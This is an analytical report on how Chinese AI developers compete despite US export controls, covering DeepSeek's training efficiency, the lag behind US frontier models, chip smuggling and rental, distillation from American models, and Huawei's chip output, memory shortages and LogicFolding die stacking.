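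With 8-bit arithmetic and overlapping of communication and computation, V3's pretraining ran at about 343 trillion operations a second per chip. That is 35% of the H800's theoretical 16-bit speed, which would be ordinary for a large run on unrestricted chips. V3 was cheap to train mainly because it needed few operations, and the engineering kept slow links between chips from offsetting that saving.

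A fourth technique saves memory when the model generates text. A transformer normally stores two sets of numbers for each earlier token: a key, which helps decide how relevant that token is, and a value, which carries its content. V3 stores one short vector c instead and can recover both from it:

c = W₁ × h

key = W₂ × c, value = W₃ × c

Here h is the token's internal representation and the W's are learned matrices. V3 also stores a small extra piece that marks the token's position. The method shrinks the stored data by up to 93.3%, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). It does little for pretraining but helps a great deal in reinforcement learning and in serving users, where chips spend much of their time waiting for memory. V4 goes further by compressing groups of tokens together. With a million tokens of text, it needs a tenth of the memory that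 its predecessor V3.2 used for the stored data.

### Whether scarcity helped

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) credits the controls with spurring these advances. On this view, the controls may have sped up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use chips more efficiently. V3's design lends this some support, since several of its techniques are most useful on chips with slow links. The industry analyst Ben Thompson took this as strong evidence that DeepSeek really had used H800s.

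RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argues that a shortage of chips also limits experiments. If less compute led to better innovation overall, small start-ups should lead the field. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the embargo on high-end chips is the company's main constraint. CSIS adds that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had been falling quickly for years, so the surprise was that a Chinese company had made the advance. US researchers soon reproduced some of the results, and US companies began adapting the methods.

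Both RAND and CSIS attribute much of DeepSeek's success to a flaw in the first export controls. The 2022 rules restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and link speed, so Nvidia reduced only the link speed and went on selling to China until October 2023. RAND argues that with effective rules, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which have less than a sixth of the H100's computing speed.

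These readings are compatible, since scarcity can prompt useful savings and still do more harm than good. But the V3 training run provides little evidence about whether developers can do without advanced chips, because an H800 calculates as fast as an H100. It is better evidence that a developer can build a strong model with a few thousand advanced chips.

### DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That implies about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, three times as much as V3. In the 16 months between the V3 and V4 releases, frontier training runs would have grown about seven- to eightfold at their historical rate of 4.2- to 4.6-fold a year. DeepSeek judged that V4-Pro's reasoning trailed that of the best models by about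 three to six months.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 in July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion for each token. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham 2026) estimates that its pretraining took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming about 35 trillion tokens. At 40% utilisation, that would take 7,800 H100s 90 days. In October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier 2026) describes as the same base model with substantially more reinforcement learning. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gave K3.1 Pro a score of 55, compared with 53 for GPT-6 Astra and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

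K3.1 Pro beat Astra's score with about a fortieth of Astra's estimated compute, which at face value is the best evidence yet for a shortcut. But the estimate for K3.1 Pro leaves out reinforcement learning, and Moonshot has not disclosed how much it did. Astra's training run was also unusually large. K3.1 Pro's base model used about a quarter as much compute as the Claude models that took just under 10^26 FLOP, which is impressive but a much smaller difference.

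Measured performance also depends on the test. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) pointed out in July that 58% of the Artificial Analysis index came from agent tasks and short coding problems. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

### How far behind they are

Analysts usually measure a model's lag as the time since a leading model first reached the same score. Many compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this comparison largely overlaps with one between American and Chinese models.

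*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the lag of open-weight models at about three months. Using a version of the Artificial Analysis index built for comparisons over time, Raschka found that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because a lag measured this way grows every day until the trailing developer releases a better model.

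The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry estimated it at six to seven months by comparing Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI, October 2026). In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). AISI later found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5 from June, a gap of around five months (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Moonshot had deliberately reduced Kimi's ability to write working exploits, which may account for part of that gap.

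The method can matter as much as the subject. scaling01 calculated the lag of a single model, Kimi K3, in several ways.

| Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, compared with the closest US models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, compared using trend lines | 2.9 |
| Epoch AI's capability index, compared with the closest US models | 4.4–5.3 |
| Epoch AI's capability index, compared using trend lines | 6.1 |
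| Forecast of how long after Claude Mythos Preview Moonshot will match it | 8.6 |

The last figure is a forecast of how long Moonshot will take to reach the leader's level, with a 90% interval of 7 to 10.6 months, rather than a measure of how long ago the leader was at Moonshot's level. It is longer because scaling01 expects Moonshot to improve more slowly than the US frontier had.

Public benchmarks may understate how far trailing developers lag, because developers can train for the kinds of question that appear in them, intentionally or not. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Sources disagree on whether the gap is narrowing. The LessWrong post found that it was smallest in January 2025, around the release of R1. But yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that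 it had narrowed from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 to 2.2 for V4-Pro, using the Artificial Analysis index.

Comparing release dates also understates how far Chinese companies lag behind American ones if the American companies hold back their strongest models for longer. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview in February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

A rough calculation relates the lag to the shortage of chips. CSIS quotes estimates by Epoch AI that algorithms improve threefold a year and training compute grows 4.6-fold, so effective compute at the frontier grows about 13.8-fold. If a follower always had a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods, its lag would be

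12 × ln(10) ÷ ln(13.8) ≈ 10.5 months

A lag of three to seven months corresponds to only a 1.9- to 4.6-fold gap in effective compute. If the tenfold figure is about right for the leading Chinese laboratories, they are making up a factor of two to five in some other way. Possible contributors include their own innovations, access to more chips than officially reported, and the use of American models.

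### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies have been able to use advanced chips beyond those they could legally import. *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) quotes an analyst at Hutong Research who says data centres abroad supply about 30% of these companies' AI computing power. Before the latest US rules, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected that overseas supply to grow from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. By comparison, Kimi K3's pretraining run, at its estimated size, would occupy less than 1% of one million H100s for three months.

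The amount of smuggling is harder to establish. CSIS cites reporting that there was almost no bulk demand for smuggled chips while the H800 was legal, because the H800 was good enough. But SemiAnalysis's estimate includes 10,000 H100s, which Nvidia could never legally sell to China, and some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek had trained R1 on H100s. DeepSeek would have good reason to hide any such chips. Its published account of V3 is plausible, but the chips used in one training run aren't necessarily all the chips the company owns.

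The rental rule that took effect on 19 November should show how much the overseas chips mattered. With about 760 H100s, the rule's threshold, a run the size of K3's would take two and a half years. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that reduced access could make a future model take longer to develop, and Alibaba's chief executive warned that the company might scale back its data centre plans. Kok and colleagues report that Nvidia has also stopped shipping H200s to China and that DeepSeek will have to wait more than a year for the latest domestic chips. Some Chinese companies have already trained large models on domestic chips, but Cunningham thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important runs.

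### Learning from stronger models

Distillation lets a developer benefit from computing that someone else has paid for. In its strict form, a student model learns to give each possible next token the same probability as a stronger teacher does. DeepSeek used this method within its own laboratory to build V4. It first trained separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then had a single student write text while the specialists supplied their own probabilities at each step. Training reduced the difference between them:

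difference = Σ p_student × ln(p_student ÷ p_teacher)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and the difference is zero when student and teacher agree completely.

An outside developer that pays to use Claude or GPT normally cannot see all of these probabilities. It can still send the model many questions and train its own model on the answers as ordinary text. It can also use the stronger model to grade the new model's answers. People in the industry call this distillation too.

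Copying a teacher model's answers saves compute because the student model doesn't have to find them by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a model may fail at a hard problem many times before it succeeds once, while a teacher can supply a worked solution immediately. Epoch AI notes that distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens, less than 0.03% of the amount used to pretrain V3, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

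DeepSeek trained several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, on R1's output. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, which gives an idea of how much of R1's ability transferred.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (hard contest mathematics) | MATH (easier contest mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
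| Student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Even a small student retained the easier mathematics well, but not harder problems or scientific knowledge. Alibaba had also already pretrained all the students. Distillation therefore adds skills to a capable model more easily than it replaces the computing needed to make one. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce compute several-fold across a broad range of abilities, though probably not tenfold. That saving is about the size of the factor that the lag leaves unexplained.

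It is much harder to overtake a teacher model through distillation than to catch up with it. The follower has to wait for the stronger model to appear, then gather its answers and train on them, while the leader works on the next one. When the teacher fails at a task, the follower has no correct answer to copy. The teacher's owner can also keep its best models private or restrict who uses them. A follower that wants to go further needs its own reinforcement learning, with its own practice tasks and chips. However, catching up through distillation leaves more computing power for original work, so it could help a laboratory that also had a major new idea.

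How much Chinese developers rely on distillation is disputed. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Moonshot attributes K3's progress to its original design, including a new way of adjusting parameters and a more selective mixture of experts. Those inventions are real, but a developer can also train an original design on another model's outputs.

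In the second half of 2026, American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, and for more than two months no Chinese laboratory released a major flagship model. Some observers concluded that distillation had been essential. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) argues that K3.1 Pro improved despite the new defences, which disproves the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. The improvement is weaker evidence against partial dependence, because K3.1 Pro builds on a base model from July and Moonshot could have collected useful answers from American models before the defences tightened.

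The next generation of Chinese base models will be a better test. If distillation has been worth a threefold saving in compute, losing it would lengthen the lag from four months to about nine at the growth rate used above. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the lag could reach nine months, and attributed this to the crackdown on distillation, export controls and the immaturity of Chinese chips. Because the rental rule arrived at almost the same time as the crackdown, a longer lag would not by itself show which restriction was responsible. Smaller or later base models would suggest a shortage of chips, while weak reasoning in a base model of the expected size would point to the loss of distillation. If the lag stays at three or four months despite both restrictions, the doubters will have underestimated what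 Chinese laboratories can do with their own methods and chips.

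## Using more, weaker or stacked chips instead of advanced ones

If Chinese laboratories lose access to Nvidia chips, the obvious substitute is a larger number of weaker Chinese ones. Rakesh Kumar, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks this would work. In his Fortune commentary *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (2025), he points out that China has lower engineering, energy and infrastructure costs and is expanding its power supply much faster than the United States. He expects China to absorb any remaining extra cost for military and strategic uses.

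Chip prices support this argument. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's best AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. The B300 does 3.4 times as many 4-bit operations per dollar, but the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. In 8-bit arithmetic, a 950DT is about half as fast as an H100, and a B300 is about two and a half times as fast. In the earlier worked example, finishing a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days took 130,000 chips that were half as fast as an H100 and reached 20% utilisation. That many 950DTs would cost $2.6 billion. At 40% utilisation, the run would need half as many 950DTs, costing $1.3 billion, or 13,000 B300s, costing $520 million. The largest of these sums is about three weeks of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget.

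Electricity adds little to the cost. If each of those 130,000 chips draws 700 watts, as the older Ascend 910C does, their electricity would cost about $20 million over the 90 days at $100 per megawatt-hour. Money is therefore less of a problem than making enough chips and getting so many to work together.

### Linking thousands of chips

In a large cluster, each chip belongs to a group with fast internal links, and a slower network joins the groups. In Nvidia's current systems, each group is one rack of 72 chips. Each chip can send 900 GB/s to the others, even when all 72 are sending at once. Outside the rack, the speed drops to 100 GB/s per chip, so engineers try to keep the heaviest traffic inside the rack.

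Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, with optical cables between the racks. Each chip can send about 400 GB/s, and the network can carry full traffic from all of them at once. By the specifications listed earlier, the 384 chips do 1.8 times as many operations a second as 72 of Nvidia's B200s. They also draw nearly four times as much power.

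Huawei planned to ship the next system, the 8,192-chip Atlas 950 SuperPoD, in the last quarter of 2026. Letting thousands of chips all send data at full speed would require an impractical number of switches, so Huawei arranged the links in layers. Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024, and a further layer of switches joins eight pods. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, but data for a distant chip passes through several shared links, where other traffic can slow it down.

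Huawei's figure of about 1,000 GB/s per chip is the rate at which a chip can send data into this network. Data may travel more slowly between some pairs of chips, and Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the capacity between distant parts of the system. If the top layer of switches could carry only a quarter of what the chips can send, for example, each chip would get 250 GB/s when every chip sent data to another pod at the same time.

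That might still be enough for some models. The 950DT does 10^15 8-bit operations a second. Under the condition given in DeepSeek's V4 report, a chip of that speed needs links of only about 163 GB/s to keep calculating while it communicates. A slower chip needs less bandwidth because it produces less data to send each second.

Mixture-of-experts models suit large groups of chips particularly well, because each chip has to hold fewer experts, which helps if its memory is limited. According to Huawei, 96% of the messages in this kind of work are only two bytes long, so the number of messages a chip can handle per second matters more than its bandwidth. Chips can also be some distance apart when they combine updates from separate copies of a model, because this happens only once per training step. Chips that split a single matrix multiplication need to be close together, because they have to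 exchange results in every layer of the model.

Larger groups of chips also break down more often. If each chip fails once every 50,000 hours on average, as assumed earlier, a SuperPoD would lose a chip about every six hours, and its optical parts would cause more failures. Nvidia had trouble manufacturing racks of just 72 chips.

### Training runs on Chinese chips

DeepSeek tried to train a major model, R2, on Huawei's chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI cites this as an example of how Huawei's programming framework, CANN, makes its chips difficult to use. Software matters even on the best hardware. In one comparison of two programs for running models on the same Nvidia system, the faster one produced almost five times as many tokens per second.

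Other developers have since trained models on Chinese chips. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) discusses five models that used them for at least some stage of development, including Meituan's LongCat-2.0-Preview and an image generator called GLM-Image. But as of June 2026, nobody was known to have pretrained any of China's top models on domestic chips. Chinese companies use them mostly to run finished models, which explains how Chinese chips could pass half of the home market by July while Nvidia still led in frontier training (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

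DeepSeek may be preparing to try training on Huawei's chips again. On 30 September it released versions of several core software libraries for them. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware by 2028, or even 2027, and call Huawei's software ecosystem mature. Epoch AI considers CANN, Huawei's software platform, years behind Nvidia's software, but says it could catch up as laboratories push the chips to their limits and expose faults for Huawei to fix, which makes the work easier for the next laboratory. The new libraries show that DeepSeek's engineers are working seriously on using Huawei's chips, but a top model pretrained entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips would be much stronger evidence of progress.

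### What China's largest sites could train

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI sites in China. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its size from satellite images in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They counted the cooling units on the roofs and estimated how much heat they could remove, which indicates how much power the computers inside can draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI servers, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Blurred fan blades and a plume of vapour suggested some of them were already running.

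Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were available when each building opened. They concluded that three of the buildings were operating and held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these chips have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

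Horinger is still large enough for a serious training run. If all its chips worked on one model at 20% utilisation, they could do 10^26 operations in about 72 days. A run the size of OpenAI's Astra would take 22 months. On this estimate, a Chinese developer could match the training compute of many 2026 Claude models with domestic chips at a single site, if the software worked and Huawei's cloud customers went without the chips.

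A developer could also spread one run over several sites. Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese data centres that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Each site would train a complete copy of the model on different text, and the sites would regularly combine their results. For a model with 400 billion parameters at two bytes each, each exchange would send 800 GB. That would take 6.4 seconds over a 125 GB/s link, which is very fast for a long-distance connection. With ten-second training steps, exchanging results after every step would slow the run badly unless the chips could keep calculating during the exchange. Exchanging results every 100 steps would add less than 1% to the training time, but the copies would diverge between exchanges, so the developer might need somewhat more compute for the same result.

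Spreading the run this way means that the chips, and the power for them, don't all have to be in one place, which helps a country whose chips are in many medium-sized data centres. It doesn't reduce the number of operations, so the developer needs at least as many chips as before. Three sites the size of Horinger would have the computing power of 243,000 H100s, and at 20% utilisation they would take about seven and a half months to complete an Astra-sized run. To finish it in 90 days, a developer would need chips equivalent to 610,000 H100s, or nearly 90% of the computing power of all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026.

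### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. The table divides these chips by type of memory, which largely determines how many of each Huawei can make. It also lists their H100-equivalents, calculated from the chips' published speeds.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100s per chip | Total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 0.5 | 380,000 |
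| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly from a stockpile | 430,000 | 0.76 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |

Huawei's total is equivalent to about 870,000 H100s, close to Epoch AI's own figure of 880,000. Nvidia will produce an estimated 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. That is about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is on average 6.6 times as fast, so Nvidia's output of computing power is roughly 25 times Huawei's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei produces no more than 6% as much computing power as Nvidia.

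The split between types of memory is partly guesswork. For example, Epoch AI estimated smuggling by looking for unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors. The total is better supported, because it agrees with a press report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips.

Huawei's own rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that the company could not make enough Ascend 950s to meet Chinese demand, according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026). *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company has postponed selling its AI chips abroad for the same reason.

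A 25-fold shortfall in supply is a much bigger obstacle than the higher price of weak chips. Doubling Huawei's utilisation relative to Nvidia's would still leave a gap of more than twelvefold. One year of Huawei's production, all used to train one model at 20% utilisation, could still complete an Astra-sized run in about two months, but that would leave no new chips for experiments, serving users or anyone else.

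### The memory bottleneck

In the near term, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's production more than processors do. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking memory dies (individual pieces of silicon), which is difficult to do reliably. Before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use the last of them in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on Chinese manufacturers, mainly CXMT, which has only just begun to make HBM in quantity.

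The Ascend 950PR is one way around the shortage. Its memory is probably similar to the kind used in phones and delivers 1.6 TB/s, half as much as the 910C's. Huawei designed the chip for reading users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory. Pretraining is largely similar work, and the 950PR's ratio of memory bandwidth to computing speed is about the same as that of an H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic. The chip may therefore be more useful for pretraining than its intended purpose suggests. It would be much less suitable for reinforcement learning, which depends more on memory speed.

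To see what Huawei could sustain without foreign memory, Epoch AI calculated its output from Chinese HBM alone. The gap with Nvidia is then the product of two ratios:

Nvidia's output ÷ Huawei's output = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of computing power per GB of HBM

| Year | Ratio of usable HBM | Ratio of computing power per GB | Gap in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 | 2.7 | about 200 |
| 2028 | 11 | 9 | about 100 |

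The first ratio shrinks quickly because CXMT is expanding. It may start 100,000 wafers of HBM a month by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. (A wafer is the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut dies.) The second ratio grows because Nvidia's processors are improving faster than Huawei's. Huawei could put more processing power beside each gigabyte of memory, but then it would need more processor wafers, which are also scarce.

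On these figures, Huawei would produce about one million H100-equivalents in 2028 and Nvidia nearly 100 million. Other Chinese chip designers would use the rest of CXMT's HBM. If they used it as effectively as Huawei does, China's total output would be about one and a half times Huawei's.

Smuggling HBM would not change this much. Epoch AI considered a case in which Huawei smuggled ten times as much as its Chinese suppliers provided in 2028. That would cost over $40 billion, which Epoch AI calls implausible, and would raise Huawei's output to only 11% of Nvidia's.

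Epoch AI made a rougher, deliberately optimistic estimate for 2030. If China increased its HBM wafer production 18-fold from the end of 2026, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. This is only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

On these projections, Huawei's 2028 output would be enough for an Astra-sized training run, but not for matching the frontier if the largest runs keep growing 4.2-fold a year. An Astra-sized run at 20% utilisation would occupy about 60% of that output for three months. At that growth rate, the largest run two years after Astra would need the equivalent of 5.4 million H100s for 90 days, even at 40% utilisation, which is more than five times Huawei's projected 2028 output.

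Huawei has since accelerated its plans and now aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations of Ascend chips, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Part of this comes from redesigning the chips for low-precision arithmetic. 4-bit numbers are easier to use for running models than for training them, so the improvement in training may be smaller. Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

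### How LogicFolding works

A chip's speed depends heavily on how many transistors fit on it. The densest chips require machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and export controls keep these machines out of China. SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's chips, uses longer-wavelength light and repeats the patterning step to create finer lines. Each step adds cost and another chance of misalignment.

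Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, cut open a Huawei phone chip and found that SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's 6-nanometre process. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could reach about 138 million and then 164 million in its next two generations, with rising cost and difficulty.

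Huawei's long-term answer is to stack dies using a technique called LogicFolding. It divides a processor between two dies and bonds them face to face, with tiny copper pads on one touching matching pads on the other. A signal that would have crossed the chip along a long wire can instead take a short vertical connection. Long wires need amplifiers, which use space and power, so shorter wires save both. Shorter wires also let the chip run faster, because its slowest signal path limits its speed.

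Stacking memory directly on a processor could also make more room for connections between the two. In current AI chips, data enters through the processor's edges. Doubling the length of each side quadruples the processor's area but only doubles its total edge length, so computing power grows faster than the room for memory connections. Memory bonded to the processor's face could connect across its whole area.

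Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. This target is easier to reach because Huawei adds up the transistors in all layers and divides by the area of one. It also seems to use a more generous formula for density than the rest of the industry. Wu Zihao, a consultant quoted in Caixin's *Huawei’s Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026), calculates that this inflates the figures by 35.7%. Applying Wu's correction to Huawei's targets gives almost exactly the densities that Ahmad and Wagner calculated independently.

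| Year | Huawei's figure (million transistors/mm²) | By the industry's usual formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (no stacking) | 155 | 114 |
| 2026 | 238 | 175 |
| 2030 | 292 | 215 |
| 2031 | 400 | 295 |

Even the corrected figures count both layers but only one layer's area. By the same method, AMD's stacked MI450X reaches 460 million in 2026, well above Huawei's target for 2031.

### The first folded chip

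Huawei began selling phones with its first folded chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in autumn 2026. 凤凰网's *华为详解麒麟9050系列* (2026) gives the company's official figures. More than 50 million bonds join the two dies, and over 5 million of them carry signals. Compared with the previous chip, the processor's top speed rose by 12.7%, graphics performance by 40%, and the speed of the part that runs AI models by 140%. These gains come from design changes as well as stacking.

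Huawei also reports that the main processor core uses 41% less power for the same performance. Most of that saving comes from lower settings. According to Epoch AI, Huawei ran the folded chip at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 volts for this test, and the old one at 2.75 GHz and 1.1 volts. A chip's switching power is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage, so these settings alone would cut it by

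1 − (0.9 ÷ 1.1)² × (2.5 ÷ 2.75) ≈ 39%

If Huawei's comparison is fair, stacking allows equal performance at those lower settings. The 12.7% increase in speed requires the full 1.1 volts, so users cannot have both benefits at once.

Huawei's claim of a 42% faster phone is relative to an older model with the Kirin 9020 chip (TrendForce, 2026). Huawei reports a smaller gain, 31%, over the previous generation of flagship phones.

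Independent teardowns confirm that the chip has two layers, but show that the second contains little logic. *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (Bùi) describes a laboratory analysis that found most of the calculating circuits on the upper die and most of the cache, a small, fast memory, directly beneath them. AMD already sells processors with cache on a separate bonded die, although Huawei's connections are much denser. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) also questions how much logic Huawei has stacked. Cache produces less heat than calculating circuits, so stacking the two is easier than stacking two full layers of logic.

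Folding also uses more silicon. Each of the two dies measures about 121 mm², according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). Because the dies are stacked, Huawei's figure of 238 million transistors per square millimetre of chip works out to 119 million per square millimetre of silicon, down from 155 million in its flat predecessor. This is a serious drawback for Huawei, which is short of factory capacity. Richard Yu, the head of its consumer business, has said that its phone and Ascend chips compete for the same limited supply of advanced manufacturing.

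### From a phone chip to an AI chip

Large dies are harder to make than small ones because each is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall randomly on the wafer, then

share of good dies = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI works through an example based on Huawei's Kirin 9020, which has an area of 137 mm², and assumes that 70% of the dies are good. That gives D = −ln(0.7) ÷ 137, or about 0.0026. At the same defect rate, only about 12% of 800 mm² dies would be good. If the factory bonds two of them without knowing which ones work, both have to be good, and the share of working stacks is 0.12 × 0.12, or less than 2%.

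| Die area | Good single dies | Working stacks of two untested dies | Working stacks per 100 pairs of dies, if tested first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | 70% | 49% | 70 |
| 400 mm² | 35% | 12% | 35 |
| 800 mm² | 12% | under 2% | 12 |

The calculation leaves out bonding failures, but in other ways it is too pessimistic. The Ascend 950 already uses two dies of about 400 mm² instead of larger ones. Manufacturers can also switch off a faulty section and sell the rest as a slower chip, which Shan and Patel say Huawei does with both processors and memory. Testing dies before bonding would avoid most of the extra loss from stacking, as the last column shows.

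Whether Huawei can do this depends partly on its tools. Bonding two whole wafers is simpler, but the factory cannot choose which dies to pair. Picking out good dies and bonding them individually takes different machines. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* quotes a Taiwanese professor, B.W. Yang, who says that strict export controls on those machines have pushed Huawei towards bonding whole wafers, but Epoch AI lists them as uncontrolled. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei has a way to avoid the worst of the yield problem.

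Early evidence on yield is mixed. Caixin reports that He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's chip business, said the folded phone chip's yield was slightly better than its predecessor's. But Huawei uses the chip only in its most expensive phones, which leads an analyst quoted by IT之家 to suspect that the yield of complete packages is still low.

Heat is the other major problem. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, or about 0.07 watts per square millimetre for a chip the size of the Kirin 9020. The Ascend 910C draws about 700 watts across two processor dies of about 665 mm² each, or roughly 0.5 watts per square millimetre, including the power for its memory. Stacking one such die on another could double that figure, and heat from the layer farther from the cooler would have to pass through the other one. The layers also expand as they warm up, which strains the bonds between them. Engineers need new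 design software to manage these problems, and researchers at Peking University have so far announced only a prototype.

### Whether Nvidia will stack denser chips first

Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia's Feynman generation, expected in 2028, will reportedly stack dies too, using TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process. Epoch AI calculates that two layers made with that process would hold over 500 million transistors per square millimetre, nearly four times as many as Huawei's unstacked Ascend chips of that year. TSMC also has more experience with stacking, having mass-produced stacked chips since 2022. Downing cites a Bloomberg report that the American chip designer Qualcomm will license patents behind LogicFolding, so the technique may spread further.

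This forecast depends on Nvidia keeping to its schedule, and some of its Rubin Ultra systems have reportedly already slipped to 2028. Epoch AI also assumes that both of Feynman's layers will use the newest process. If one of them is an older die, the density advantage will be smaller. But even if Feynman were two years late, it would arrive in the same year as the first folded Ascend and still have much denser transistors.

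Huawei could also move faster than analysts expect. It will make millions of folded phone chips before 2030, which gives its engineers plenty of practice reducing defects. China has a strong chip-packaging industry, and the Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses the same kind of bonding. Chinese companies are buying the equipment quickly. Their share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines, rose from 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Export controls don't cover most of the tools for a two-layer stack, but they do cover some of those needed for three or more layers.

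Stacked memory might change the estimates more than stacked logic. CXMT uses most of its memory wafers for ordinary memory and only about 9% for HBM in 2026. If Huawei learned to bond ordinary memory directly to its processors and get enough bandwidth from it, the shortage of HBM would matter much less. No Ascend chip on Huawei's published roadmap before 2030 uses such a design.

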